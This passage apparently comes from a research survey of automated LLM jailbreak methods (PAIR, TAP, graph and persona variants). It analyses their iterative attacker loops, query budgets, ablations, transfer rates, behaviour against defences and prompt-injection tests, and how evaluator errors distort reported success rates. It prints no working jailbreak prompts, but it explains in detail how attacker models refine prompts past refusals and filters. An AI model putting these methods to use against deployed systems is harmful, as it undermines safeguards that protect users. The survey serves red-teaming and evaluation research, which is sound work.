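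The score contributes less to the revisions than the pseudocode might suggest. The attacker's system prompt describes the score as a rating from 1 to 10. In the first version, GPT-4 produced these ratings, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. After comparing six evaluators, Chao and colleagues switched to Llama Guard for the revised version, and in these experiments it returned only "safe" or "unsafe". A stream stops at its first success, so every attempt in the history is a failure, and with a two-valued evaluator every failure has the same score. The score therefore gives the attacker no information beyond the fact that the loop is still running, so only the wording of the target's replies can guide its revisions.

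### Many streams at once

PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel. They all have the same objective, but each keeps its own history, and the program stops them all when one succeeds. Each stream sends the target at most $K$ prompts, so the target receives at most $N \times K$ prompts for each objective.

In the first version's experiments, the target ran at a temperature of zero, so it always chose its most probable next token and would have given the same response to a repeated prompt. The attacker ran at a temperature of one, which made its output more random. The streams therefore differed only because the attacker's samples differed. A slightly different first prompt could draw a different refusal, which would lead to a different revision.

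### The two sets of results

The October 2023 version used 50 requests from AdvBench. Chao and colleagues selected them to avoid duplicates, which are common in the full set. For example, 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-building instructions. The attacker was Vicuna-13B, which ran 20 streams of depth 3, for at most 60 queries per request. The main experiment in the revised version used the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. Its attacker was Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, which ran 30 streams of depth 3, for at most 90 queries per behaviour. The success rates below are the shares of behaviours for which at least one prompt succeeded.

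| Target | Success, 2023 version | Average queries per success, 2023 version | Success, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 11.9 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% |
| PaLM-2 (2023), Gemini Pro (revised) | 72% | 14.6 | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10% | 33.8 | 4% |
| Claude 2 (2023), Claude 2.1 (revised) | 6% | 17.7 | 0% |

All of these targets are now obsolete. The behaviours, attacker, budget and evaluator all changed between the two experiments, so the drop from 62% to 48% on GPT-4 does not show that the model became safer.

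The twenty queries in the paper's title and the averages it reports cover only successful attacks, leaving out the behaviours on which PAIR used its whole query budget and failed. For GPT-4 in the 2023 version, 31 successes took an average of 16.6 queries and 19 failures took 60 each, for a total of about 1,655 queries, or 53 per success. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives about 574 queries per success instead of 33.8. A tester planning a query budget needs the larger figures because nobody knows in advance which behaviours will fail.

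Even so, PAIR needed far fewer queries than the 256,000 listed for GCG, and it ran faster. The 2023 version of the paper gives an average running time of about 150 minutes for GCG on an A100 graphics processor and five minutes for PAIR. An appendix to the revised version lists 5,120 queries for GCG on the same 50 requests, which reduces PAIR's query advantage on Vicuna from more than 20,000-fold to about 400-fold. If the attacker is a commercial model such as GPT-3.5, the tester does not need a graphics processor.

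GCG scored 54% on Llama 2 in the 2023 version, compared with 10% for PAIR. Chao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's extensive safety training protected it especially against readable, prompt-level attacks. They also ran the model with its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. AutoDAN scored higher than PAIR on Llama 2 but was tested without a system prompt, so the scores don't show which method is stronger.

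The 2023 version also cut each reply off after 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which is enough to distinguish a refusal from the start of an answer. But the evaluator was supposed to reserve its top score for detailed answers, and 150 tokens is hardly enough to judge whether the target would have gone on to give complete and correct instructions.

### Reusing the prompts on other models and against defences

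Because PAIR's prompts are readable and work on their own, Chao and colleagues could try the successful ones on other targets. In the 2023 version, prompts found on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna 60% of the time, on GPT-3.5 43%, on PaLM-2 27% and on Llama 2 3%. None worked on either of the two Claude models. Prompts found on Vicuna transferred less well. They worked 18% of the time on PaLM-2, 12% on GPT-3.5 and 6% on GPT-4.

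The transfer rates are percentages of successful prompts, about 30 from GPT-4 and 50 from Vicuna. The GPT-4 prompts seem to have been stronger, perhaps because an attack on a better-defended model has to be more convincing. Chao and colleagues also report that PAIR's Vicuna prompts transferred more readily than GCG's suffixes to every model on which either worked. But the gap is only one prompt on GPT-3.5 (six against five, or 12% against 10%) and one on GPT-4 (three against two, or 6% against 4%). It is larger on PaLM-2, at nine prompts against three. The researchers add that model providers may by then have patched the published suffix attacks, so GCG's figures may understate how well such attacks transfer in principle.

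The revised version of the paper tests PAIR's prompts against two defences: a perplexity filter of the kind that had stopped GCG in the AutoDAN experiments, and SmoothLLM, which four of PAIR's six authors had developed. SmoothLLM makes several copies of an incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and bases its answer on how the model responds to most of the copies. A GCG suffix depends on an exact string of tokens, so a few changed characters usually break it, whereas a person or a model can still follow an English sentence with some typos.

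The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both blocked a smaller share of PAIR's prompts than of GCG's suffixes. The filter blocked fewer of PAIR's prompts than SmoothLLM did, as one would expect of prompts written in normal English. SmoothLLM blocked many of them, presumably because a long fictional scenario can lose its effect when enough of its words are misspelled.

However, these tests reused prompts that PAIR had found on undefended models, so the attacker never saw how a defended model replied. A fresh search against the defended system might well have done better, as Samvelyan and colleagues' search did against their retrained Llama 2. The results are best read as a lower limit on what PAIR could achieve against SmoothLLM or the filter.

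PAIR is still used as a standard test. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses it as one of four attacks on reasoning models, in the version that stops when the evaluator gives a score of 10. The testing platform aiXamine also includes it. *PAIR*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, describes a test that runs the loop on AdvBench questions until the target gives an unsafe response or the iterations run out. Tests called PAIR can differ in attacker, evaluator, depth and number of streams, so a PAIR score means little without those details.

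### How much the revisions contribute

PAIR's distinctive feature is that the attacker uses refusals to revise its prompts. With thirty streams, however, the attacker also gets thirty first prompts, and any that succeed do so without feedback from a refusal.

Chao and colleagues tested the effect of stream length with Vicuna attacking GPT-3.5 on thirty tasks, in streams of up to eight rounds. Jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that, and streams of two rounds were the most efficient. Performance got worse in streams of more than 50 rounds, and they suspect that the attacker got stuck repeating nearly the same text. A long history of similar failures plausibly makes this more likely, since a language model tends to continue patterns in its context.

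The finding about depth two is the best evidence in the paper that revision helps. Depth two can be more efficient than depth one only if the second query in a stream succeeds more often than the first. Otherwise, testers would do at least as well by starting a new stream after each failed attempt. Seeing one refusal therefore seems to have helped the attacker on GPT-3.5.

The falling returns after that are harder to interpret, because the streams that reach a late round are not a fair sample. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success in every round, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. In the first round, 26% of all queries succeed. Many of the easy streams then stop, so the hard ones make up more of the remainder, and the rate drops to 18% in the second round and 12% in the third. The attacker would appear to be getting worse, although its chance of success on any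 given task never changed. Some of the decline that Chao and colleagues observed may have this cause, but the repetition in very deep streams is a real and separate problem.

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it mattered, give some further evidence. In the 2023 version of the paper, Chao and colleagues ran them on the 50 AdvBench requests with PaLM-2 as the target.

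| Variant | Success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna as attacker, full instructions | 72% | 14.6 |
| Vicuna, without the example prompts | 70% | 21.3 |
| Vicuna, without the improvement step | 56% | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 as attacker, full instructions | 58% | 15.8 |

Removing the examples reduced the number of successes from 36 to 35, but the successful attacks took longer, and the prompts became more direct and less inventive. Shorter instructions also use fewer tokens per call, so a tester could use the saved tokens to run more streams. Removing the improvement step reduced the number of successes by eight. Chao and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning makes the search more effective. This may well be right, but the variant doesn't measure the value of feedback as a whole, because an attacker without the improvement step still sees the earlier prompts, replies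 and scores.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than Vicuna on standard benchmarks but was a worse attacker. Chao and colleagues offer three possible reasons: GPT-3.5's safety training may have made it less likely to use unethical approaches, Vicuna may have followed the system prompt more faithfully, and the program could control the format of Vicuna's output. They had rejected Llama 2 as an attacker because it often refused even harmless requests.

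None of these comparisons is very precise. In the revised version, the same default setting scores 88% in the main experiment and 93% in the test of the attacker's instructions, with no change in the stated method. A two-point gap between variants is therefore no evidence of a real difference, and a gap of fourteen or sixteen points on only 50 requests is suggestive at best.

A more direct test of the loop would compare PAIR with an attacker that uses the same number of queries but writes ninety independent prompts and receives no replies. Any advantage for PAIR would then have to come from the feedback.

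### Dividing a fixed budget between breadth and depth

How best to split ninety queries between streams and rounds depends on how the chance of success changes with depth. If $p_k$ is the chance that a stream succeeds in round $k$, given that it has failed so far, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent streams succeeds within $K$ rounds is

$$1-\left[\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)\right]^N$$

The product is the chance that one stream fails in every round, and raising it to the power $N$ gives the chance that all $N$ streams do.

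Suppose a stream has a 5% chance of success in each of its first two rounds, 3% in the third and practically none afterwards. One stream fails with a probability of $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 = 0.875$. Thirty streams of depth 3 all fail with a probability of $0.875^{30}$, or about 2%, so the attack succeeds about 98% of the time. Three streams of depth 30 also use up to ninety queries, but they succeed with a probability of only $1 - 0.875^3$, or about 33%, because the rounds after the third add almost nothing.

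This explains why PAIR uses many short streams, but the example does not show that revising is useful. Ninety streams of one round would succeed 99% of the time, slightly more often than thirty streams of three, because a second attempt in the same stream has the same 5% chance as a fresh start and a third attempt has a lower chance.

Revising a prompt is better than starting a new stream when the revision is more likely to succeed. Suppose the second-round chance is 10% instead of 5%, with a smaller budget of twelve queries to make the differences easier to see. Twelve streams of depth 1 succeed 46% of the time, six of depth 2 succeed 61% of the time, and four of depth 3 succeed 53% of the time. The best depth is the one that produces the most successes per query on average, and a tester can estimate it from a small trial run before using the full budget. The best depth probably differs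 between targets, and Chao and colleagues' depth experiment covered only GPT-3.5.

The formula also assumes that every stream has the same, independent chance of success, which overstates the benefit of running many streams. Suppose each stream has a 25% chance on half of the behaviours, and the target always refuses on the other half. The average chance per stream is still about 12.5%, as in the first example, but thirty streams now succeed on about half of the behaviours instead of 98%, and adding more streams can't raise that above half. Streams with the same attacker and the same instructions may well fail on the same behaviours, since the attacker is likely to produce similar prompts in each. Varying the instructions, as the three styles do, should reduce this overlap.

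PAIR also sets each stream's share of the budget before the attack begins, so a stream whose last prompt nearly worked gets the same number of further attempts as one whose prompts have drifted off topic. The attacker does not use what it learns from replies in one stream to revise prompts in another.

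## TAP: branching and pruning the attacker's attempts (December 2023)

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) decides during the attack which lines of attempts should get more queries. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues built it on PAIR in *Tree of Attacks* (2023) and kept PAIR's instructions for the attacker. When they ran PAIR, they noticed that it wasted queries in two ways. Many streams opened with nearly the same prompt, probably because the attacker starts each one from identical instructions. Most of the attacker's prompts also drifted off topic, so even a full answer would not have met the objective.

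### The four steps

The search grows a tree in which every node holds one prompt. It starts from a root that contains the objective and an empty history, and each round has four steps:

1. Branch. For every prompt at the tips of the tree, the attacker writes $b$ different revisions. As in PAIR, it writes down an improvement before each one.
2. Discard off-topic prompts. The evaluator answers yes or no to the question of whether a prompt asks for the same information as the objective, ignoring any story wrapped around it. The program deletes the prompts that fail, so they never cost a query.
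3. Query and score. The target answers each remaining prompt, and the evaluator grades the answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. Keep the best. If more than $w$ prompts remain, the program keeps the $w$ with the highest scores and deletes the others.

The number $b$ is the branching factor, $w$ is the width, and the depth $d$ is the maximum number of rounds. In the shop example, where the objective is a staff discount code, the second step would delete a prompt that asks which offers are open to all customers this week. The chatbot would answer that prompt, but the answer would not contain the code.

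Each node stores the prompts, replies and scores on the path that led to it, and the attacker receives only that path when it writes the next revisions. Two branches can therefore try unrelated approaches without influencing each other. With $b=1$ and without the second and fourth steps, the tree is a single chain of revisions, which is one PAIR stream.

### The query budget

The pseudocode allows at most

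$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b\cdot\min(b^i, w)$$

queries per objective, where $\min(b^i,w)$ is the number of prompts that can enter a round. Mehrotra and colleagues used $b=4$, $w=10$ and $d=10$. The root produces 4 prompts in the first round, and each of those produces 4 more, which makes 16 in the second. The program then cuts the 16 to 10, so every later round has at most 40. The total is $4+16+8\times 40=340$. Their paper gives the simpler and looser bound $w\times b\times d=400$.

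The averages were far lower, mostly between 12 and 29, because the search stops at its first success and the topic check removes many candidates. These figures count only queries to the target, and the evaluator also checks each candidate's topic once and grades each reply once. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, Mehrotra and colleagues put the total cost at under three dollars per objective for each commercial target they priced.

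### Results against PAIR

The main experiment used the 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had selected. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, and GPT-4 also decided which attacks to report as successes. The table gives the share of requests with a reported success and, in brackets, the average number of queries per request. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which Llama Guard checked each reply and replaced any it classed as unsafe with a refusal.

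| Target | TAP | PAIR | TAP, with Llama Guard | PAIR, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (11.8) | 94% (14.7) | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.0) | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 60% (39.6) | 84% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 44% (47.1) | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 78% (40.3) | 96% | 76% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% (16.2) | 86% (27.6) | 78% | 48% |
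| Gemini Pro | 96% (12.4) | 81% (11.3) | 90% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 24% (55.0) | 44% | 48% |

All of these targets are now obsolete. The later ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024, when Mehrotra and colleagues extended their tests.

TAP found more jailbreaks than PAIR on every unprotected target in the table, usually with fewer queries. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 15 more of the 50 requests than PAIR did, a gap of 30 percentage points that is too large to attribute to chance. Neither method had much success against Llama 2.

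The query counts without Llama Guard include requests on which the attack failed, unlike Chao and colleagues' published averages, so dividing each count by the success rate gives the average number of queries per success. On GPT-4, TAP needed 32 queries per success and PAIR needed 66. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP needed 194 and PAIR 229, although TAP used about twice as many queries per request as PAIR.

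However, TAP could make up to 340 queries, while PAIR stopped after 60, as its average of exactly 60 on Llama 2 shows. Some of TAP's lead on Claude 3 Opus presumably comes from its longer search. On GPT-4o, TAP averaged only 16 queries, so the higher limit explains much less of the difference there.

Mehrotra and colleagues also graded the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. TAP still led, with 74% against 60% on GPT-4 and 76% against 58% on GPT-4 Turbo, but these gaps were about half as large as when GPT-4 did the grading. On GPT-4o the gap grew, to 88% against 62%. A further test on 123 new requests gave nearly the same results as the first, with 89% against 60% on GPT-4. This shows that the settings were not tuned to the original 50 requests. However, a language model had written the new requests as variations on those 50, so the test provides little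 evidence about other kinds of objective.

TAP's prompts transferred to other models about as often as PAIR's, though which method did better varied by model. Of the 42 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 31 (74%) also worked on Gemini Pro, compared with 12 of PAIR's 22 (55%). On GPT-4, PAIR's prompts transferred more often, with 18 of 22 working (82%) compared with 24 of 42 for TAP (57%). Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may succeed only on requests that are easy on any model, which would help its prompts transfer. Because TAP started with more successful prompts, it usually produced more that transferred.

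### The results with Llama Guard

Putting Llama Guard in front of the target lowered TAP's success rate by at most 20 percentage points. Each blocked reply reaches the attacker as a refusal, and the attacker revises its prompt until the target answers and the filter lets the answer through.

Some of the other figures are odd, because a filter that only removes replies should never help an attacker. TAP scored slightly higher with the filter on Vicuna and GPT-4o, and PAIR's score on Claude 3 Opus doubled from 24% to 48%. TAP's small increases are within the variation to expect between two runs on 50 requests, but PAIR's increase is too large for that, so both of its scores on Claude 3 Opus are hard to trust.

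PAIR's query counts from this experiment are also suspect. PAIR reportedly averaged 15.3 queries on GPT-4 Turbo, but 78% of its attacks failed, and each failure should have used 60 queries. The average should therefore be at least 47, so the published figure probably covers only the successful attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that TAP sends more queries than PAIR to protected models, but these counts don't establish that.

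### How much branching and pruning contribute

To find out which change mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed each in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Without the topic check, the search needed more than twice as many queries. It also succeeded less often, which is surprising at first because the target received every prompt the full version would have sent, plus others.

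The limit on width explains this. Suppose the attacker writes 40 prompts in a round, of which 30 are off topic and 10 are on topic, and the target refuses all 10. The evaluator's instructions give the lowest grade to both refusals and irrelevant answers, so all 40 prompts tie at 1. The program breaks ties arbitrarily, so on average only two or three of the 10 places go to on-topic prompts. If the evaluator instead gives the friendly but useless answers a 2, the off-topic prompts take all 10 places and the search drops every on-topic prompt.

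Mehrotra and colleagues found that an off-topic prompt in the attacker's history made its next prompt up to 50% more likely to be off topic too.

The 12-point loss in success is only six requests, so the saving in queries is the firmer result. But the reported saving doesn't fit the pseudocode. Without the topic check, every failed request should use all 340 queries, so 14 failures out of 50 would alone bring the average to 95. Mehrotra and colleagues must have run a program that sometimes stopped earlier, or calculated the average differently.

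Removing branching did more harm. A single chain uses few queries, so the experiment ran the version without branching 40 times per request and counted a success if any run succeeded. It still reached only 48%, two requests more than PAIR. The average of 33.1 queries suggests that many of the 40 chains ended after a query or two, presumably because a chain cannot continue once the topic check deletes its only new prompt. With branching, the other three prompts can remain when one is deleted. The result therefore partly measures the harm the topic check does to a single chain.

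The ablation never removed the fourth step, which keeps the highest-scoring prompts, but another experiment tested it indirectly. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the grades from 1 to 10 with a yes or no, so all failed attempts tied and the program chose arbitrarily which prompts to keep. The success rate was 86% with 23.4 queries, practically the same as with full grades. Ranking the failed attempts apparently added nothing on GPT-4 Turbo.

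One reason may be that the program seldom used the ranking. It has no prompts to cut until the end of the second round. By then it can have sent up to 20 queries, and the average search ended after 22.5. Grades might matter more on a target such as Claude 3 Opus, where searches ran much longer.

TAP's success rate depended much more on the evaluator than on the attacker's instructions. With simplified instructions that left out PAIR's worked examples and written improvement, TAP still reached a success rate of 82% on GPT-4 Turbo, with 35 queries. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the evaluator, the rate fell to 4%, because GPT-3.5 kept declaring success too early and ended the search after four or five queries.

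### Sharing what one branch has learned

In TAP, if one branch finds an approach that nearly works, only its descendants can build on it, and the search for the next objective starts from nothing. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, January 2025) added a shared memory. GAP collects the highest-scoring paths from all branches and all earlier objectives, and shows the ten best each time the attacker writes a new prompt. The other steps are the same as in TAP.

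They tested GAP on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with $b=5$, $w=3$ and $d=5$. Averaged over GPT-3.5, Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B, TAP succeeded on 82.7% of requests with 19.1 queries. GAP succeeded on 94.7% with 10.8 queries using the same Vicuna attacker, and on 98.7% with 7.1 queries using the much larger Mistral-123B. With the Vicuna attacker, GAP's success rate was 22 points higher than TAP's on Gemma but identical on Qwen.

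The query counts suggest that GAP's gain came from the larger attacker or from earlier objectives. Against Gemma, GAP with the Mistral attacker needed an average of 4.2 queries, and the first round alone can have five, so most searches must have ended in that round, before there were any branches to share between. Because GAP keeps its memory from one request to the next, later requests benefit from earlier ones. The 50 results are therefore not independent, and a different order could give different scores. Running GAP with the memory cleared after each request would show how much sharing between branches helps.

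All three targets were fairly weak. Schwartz and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, say business constraints kept them from testing other models, such as Claude, Gemini and Llama.

They also ran the prompts through detectors. A perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt but only 2% of TAP's and GAP's. Prompt Guard, a small classifier for spotting attacks, caught 22% of TAP's and 16% of GAP's. After further training on prompts that GAP had generated, it caught 70% of GAP's.

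A second graph method, *Graph of Attacks* (2025), gives every branch access to a shared log of attempts. Its filter also grades each candidate prompt for relevance to the objective and sends only the highest-graded ones to the target. TAP makes its final selection later, after the target has answered, so it uses queries on prompts it then discards.

### Several attackers with different personas

The branches of a TAP tree can still resemble one another, because one attacker writes them all from the same instructions. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, May 2026) addressed this by running several TAP searches in parallel, each with a different invented persona. A language model gives each persona an age, a job, an education and a life story, and a second model rewords the objective as something this person might want. The attacker must write in the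 persona's voice, and it also receives cards describing two attack strategies, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. All the searches stop when one succeeds.

The target was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and the objectives were again the 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used a branching factor of 3, a width of 10 and a depth of 10, but the persona method (PCAP) ran a separate tree of that size for each of its six personas. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success and the average number of queries.

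| Attacker | TAP | PCAP | PCAP, told to seek an affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% (56) | 97.3% (90) | 96.6% (133) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% (37) | 98.7% (169) | 81.2% (262) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% (69) | 98.0% (136) | 89.2% (222) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% (30) | 100% (88) | 98.0% (130) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% (53) | 99.3% (99) | 95.2% (144) |

The last column matters for a fair comparison. TAP inherited PAIR's instruction to make the target's reply begin with an affirmative sentence. Morasso and colleagues noticed that some attackers copied that sentence into their prompts, and they removed the instruction from PCAP but not from TAP. When they left it in both, PCAP with Granite 3.3 8B did worse than TAP while using seven times as many queries. With Llama and the smaller Granite model, PCAP still beat TAP by 39 and 48 points, so the difference in instructions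 cannot account for those improvements.

The strategy cards seem to contribute more to the success rate than the personas. With Llama, adding only the cards to TAP raised the success rate by 34.7 points, out of a total gain of 39.6. The personas mainly increased the number of different successful prompts per request. They also spread the attacks over more strategies, whereas TAP's successes relied heavily on role play.

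Whether PCAP uses queries more efficiently than TAP depends on the attacker model. With Llama, PCAP found one successful prompt for every 30 queries, compared with 78 for TAP. With Granite 3.3 8B, PCAP needed 85 queries and TAP needed 35. A tester using Granite would therefore get more successful prompts for the same number of queries by running TAP repeatedly, provided that the repeated runs kept finding new ones.

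Morasso and colleagues then trained three other models to refuse a set of 300 PCAP prompts and attacked them again with new searches. The attack success rate against Granite 3.3 8B fell from 100% to between 34% and 76%, depending on the attacker. Against Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at 97% or higher, although the attacks needed two to four times as many queries.

### PAIR and TAP as baselines in 2025 and 2026

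Researchers still compare new attacks with both methods. *JailbreakSkill* (August 2026) uses PAIR and TAP as baselines on targets that include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

PAIR and TAP have little room to improve on older open models. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports success rates of 94% for PAIR and 98% for TAP on Mistral-7B. TAP can also break GPT-OSS 120B, a more recent and better-defended model, though its success rate ranged from 41% to 94% depending on the attacker.

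PAIR was the most effective of ten attacks on Gemini and GPT models in *LJ-Bench* (2026), a set of requests based on crimes in United States law. On the Gemini models, however, an attack that rewords the request with five persuasion techniques and doesn't revise it after a refusal did almost as well. For those targets, a persuasive first prompt may work nearly as well as PAIR's whole loop.

Some developers and researchers have adapted TAP to prompt injection, where the attacker's text reaches the model inside an e-mail or a document. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a model report from Google, describes security tests in which the company used TAP to try to make a model disclose private information while it summarized an e-mail. TAP's success rate was already very high on Gemini 1.5 Flash and rose by 16.2% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the newer models resisted some other attacks better. Google attributes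 the increase to more capable models being better at following the elaborate scenarios that TAP writes.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack with TAP. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested TAP on models that use tools such as e-mail and banking software. An attack counted only if the model carried out the injected action. With GPT-5 as the attacker, 44.6% of attempts worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.5% on GPT-5. Four separate searches per task found a working injection for about 14% of tasks on GPT-5. The topic check did not help in this setting, so Hofer and colleagues left it out.

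A paper that proposes a new attack can report a low score for PAIR or TAP because it ran them with a small query budget. *ASTRA* (2025) ran PAIR with two streams of five rounds, which allows 10 queries instead of the original 60 or 90. It ran TAP with a width of 2 and a depth of 5. With the original branching factor of 4, that would allow 36 queries instead of 340.

Other papers test only prompts from earlier TAP runs. *AutoRISE* (2026) sends each new target, unchanged, 104 prompts that TAP had produced against GPT-5.2 with Grok 3 as the attacker and a depth of 3. The result measures how well those prompts transfer, and a fresh TAP search against the new target could score much higher.

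## How evaluators score responses, and how their errors distort results (2023 to 2026)

An evaluator can err by counting a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or a successful attack as a failure (a false negative). The evaluator in the shop example, which searches each reply for the discount code, would produce a false negative if the chatbot spelled out the code with spaces between the letters. The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the evaluator counts as successes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it counts as failures.

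### Kinds of evaluator

The evaluator that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases like AutoDAN's. The list that Chao and colleagues reprint from the GCG work includes "legally", "creativity" and "self-care". A harmful answer could easily use these words and be miscounted as a refusal.

A trained classifier is a model further trained on labelled replies. Examples include GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa, Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier released with *HarmBench*. Classifiers take little compute to run, and anyone with the weights can reproduce their results, but each applies the definition of harm it learned in training. Llama Guard checks replies against a list of unsafe categories, so it may count a harmful reply as a successful attack even if the reply has nothing to do with the attack's objective.

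A prompted model is a general chat model that receives the objective, the reply and written grading instructions. It answers yes or no, or gives a grade, as GPT-4 did in the first version of PAIR. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) covers 37 models and five types of prompt, and treats each combination as a separate judge because the result depends on both. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that the choice of model and prompt also strongly affects how well an evaluator resists manipulation. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) report in *JailbreakBench* that Llama-3-70B often refused to grade replies under PAIR's instructions and needed new ones, and that the smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new instructions.

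A panel combines the verdicts of several evaluators, usually by majority vote or by taking the median grade. This helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes.

Human labels are the standard for checking all of these, but labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and people don't always agree. In both comparisons below, three experts labelled every reply and agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

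### Two comparisons with human labels

For the revised version of PAIR, Chao and colleagues tested six evaluators on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, using the experts' majority vote as the correct answer. *JailbreakBench* ran the same test with a partly different set of evaluators on 300 pairs, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell gives agreement with the experts, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, in that order.

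| Evaluator | PAIR's 100 pairs | *JailbreakBench*'s 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 88%, 16%, 7% | 90%, 10%, 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 74%, 7%, 51% | not tested |
| Refusal keywords | 80%, 23%, 16% | 56%, 64%, 9% |
| BERT classifier | 66%, 4%, 74% | not tested |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81%, 11%, 30% | not tested |
| Llama Guard | 76%, 7%, 47% | 72%, 9%, 61% |
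| Llama Guard 2 | not tested | 88%, 13%, 11% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | not tested | 78%, 27%, 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | not tested | 91%, 12%, 6% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often in the first test, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard. They thought it more important to avoid counting harmless replies as jailbreaks than to catch every real one, even if this lowered the success rates of all attacks. Llama Guard is also open, so other researchers can repeat the experiments exactly. Chao and colleagues reported that it had the lowest false positive rate, but the BERT classifier's was lower. The BERT classifier was still a poor choice because it missed almost three quarters of the jailbreaks.

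Based on the percentages, 43 of the 100 replies were jailbreaks. GPT-4 correctly identified 40 of them and wrongly accepted 9 other replies, so it would have reported 49 successes. Llama Guard correctly identified 23 and wrongly accepted 4, so it would have reported 27. About 82% of GPT-4's reported successes were real, compared with 85% of Llama Guard's. Choosing the more cautious Llama Guard therefore made each reported success only slightly more trustworthy, while its total of 27 was well below the true 43.

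In a real search, jailbreaks are usually much rarer than in this test set. If only 5 replies in 100 were jailbreaks and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4 would correctly label nearly all 5 as jailbreaks but also mislabel about 15 of the other replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard would correctly label about 3 and mislabel about 7. With either evaluator, most reported jailbreaks would be false.

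The keyword list's agreement fell from 80% to 56% in the second test, presumably because that test included harmless requests. The target answers these without any refusal phrase, so the list counts each answer as a jailbreak. An evaluator's measured error rate therefore depends partly on the replies it is tested on. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the *HarmBench* classifier's agreement as comparable to GPT-4's, but on these 300 pairs the classifier's agreement was 12 points lower.

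### Steering the search and reporting the result

During a search, the evaluator's scores determine when to stop and, in methods such as TAP, which prompts to keep. Afterwards, its verdicts also determine the published success rate. When Mehrotra and colleagues tried other evaluators inside TAP, they separated these two roles by using GPT-4 for the final count each time.

With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, searches stopped too early, and the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. Using a keyword list as the evaluator also gave 4%, with an average of 5.6 queries. Both evaluators probably counted most of the attacks as successes, since even a few searches that ran to the limit would have made the average number of queries much higher. These false positives lowered the real success rate by ending searches early, but they would have greatly raised the published rate if the same evaluator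 had also counted the successes.

TAP did better with Llama Guard as the evaluator guiding the attack, succeeding on 26% of requests with an average of 78.7 queries. Llama Guard received only the target's reply, not the attacker's prompt, and this version of TAP had no topic check. The missing check cannot explain the whole drop from 84%, because TAP with GPT-4 and no topic check reached 72%.

When the same evaluator guides the search and counts the final successes, as GPTFuzzer's classifier does, the search favours prompts that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and the same mistakes then distort the final count. *HarmBench* found that several earlier papers had reported the same metric their attacks optimised, and it recommends counting successes with a classifier that the search has never used. Rainbow Teaming's archive showed the effect when its search overfitted to Llama Guard. Training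 the attacker's weights on the scores increases the pressure to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

Some new systems still use one evaluator both to guide the attacker during a conversation and to decide whether the attack succeeded. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which does this, compared three candidate evaluators on 300 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of reported violations that are real. *ATTCK-R* chose GPT-OSS-20B, with an estimated false positive rate of 12% and false negative rate of 15%, and estimated the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points either way.

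That margin is too narrow for most success rates. If $p$ is the true rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate, the expected reported rate is

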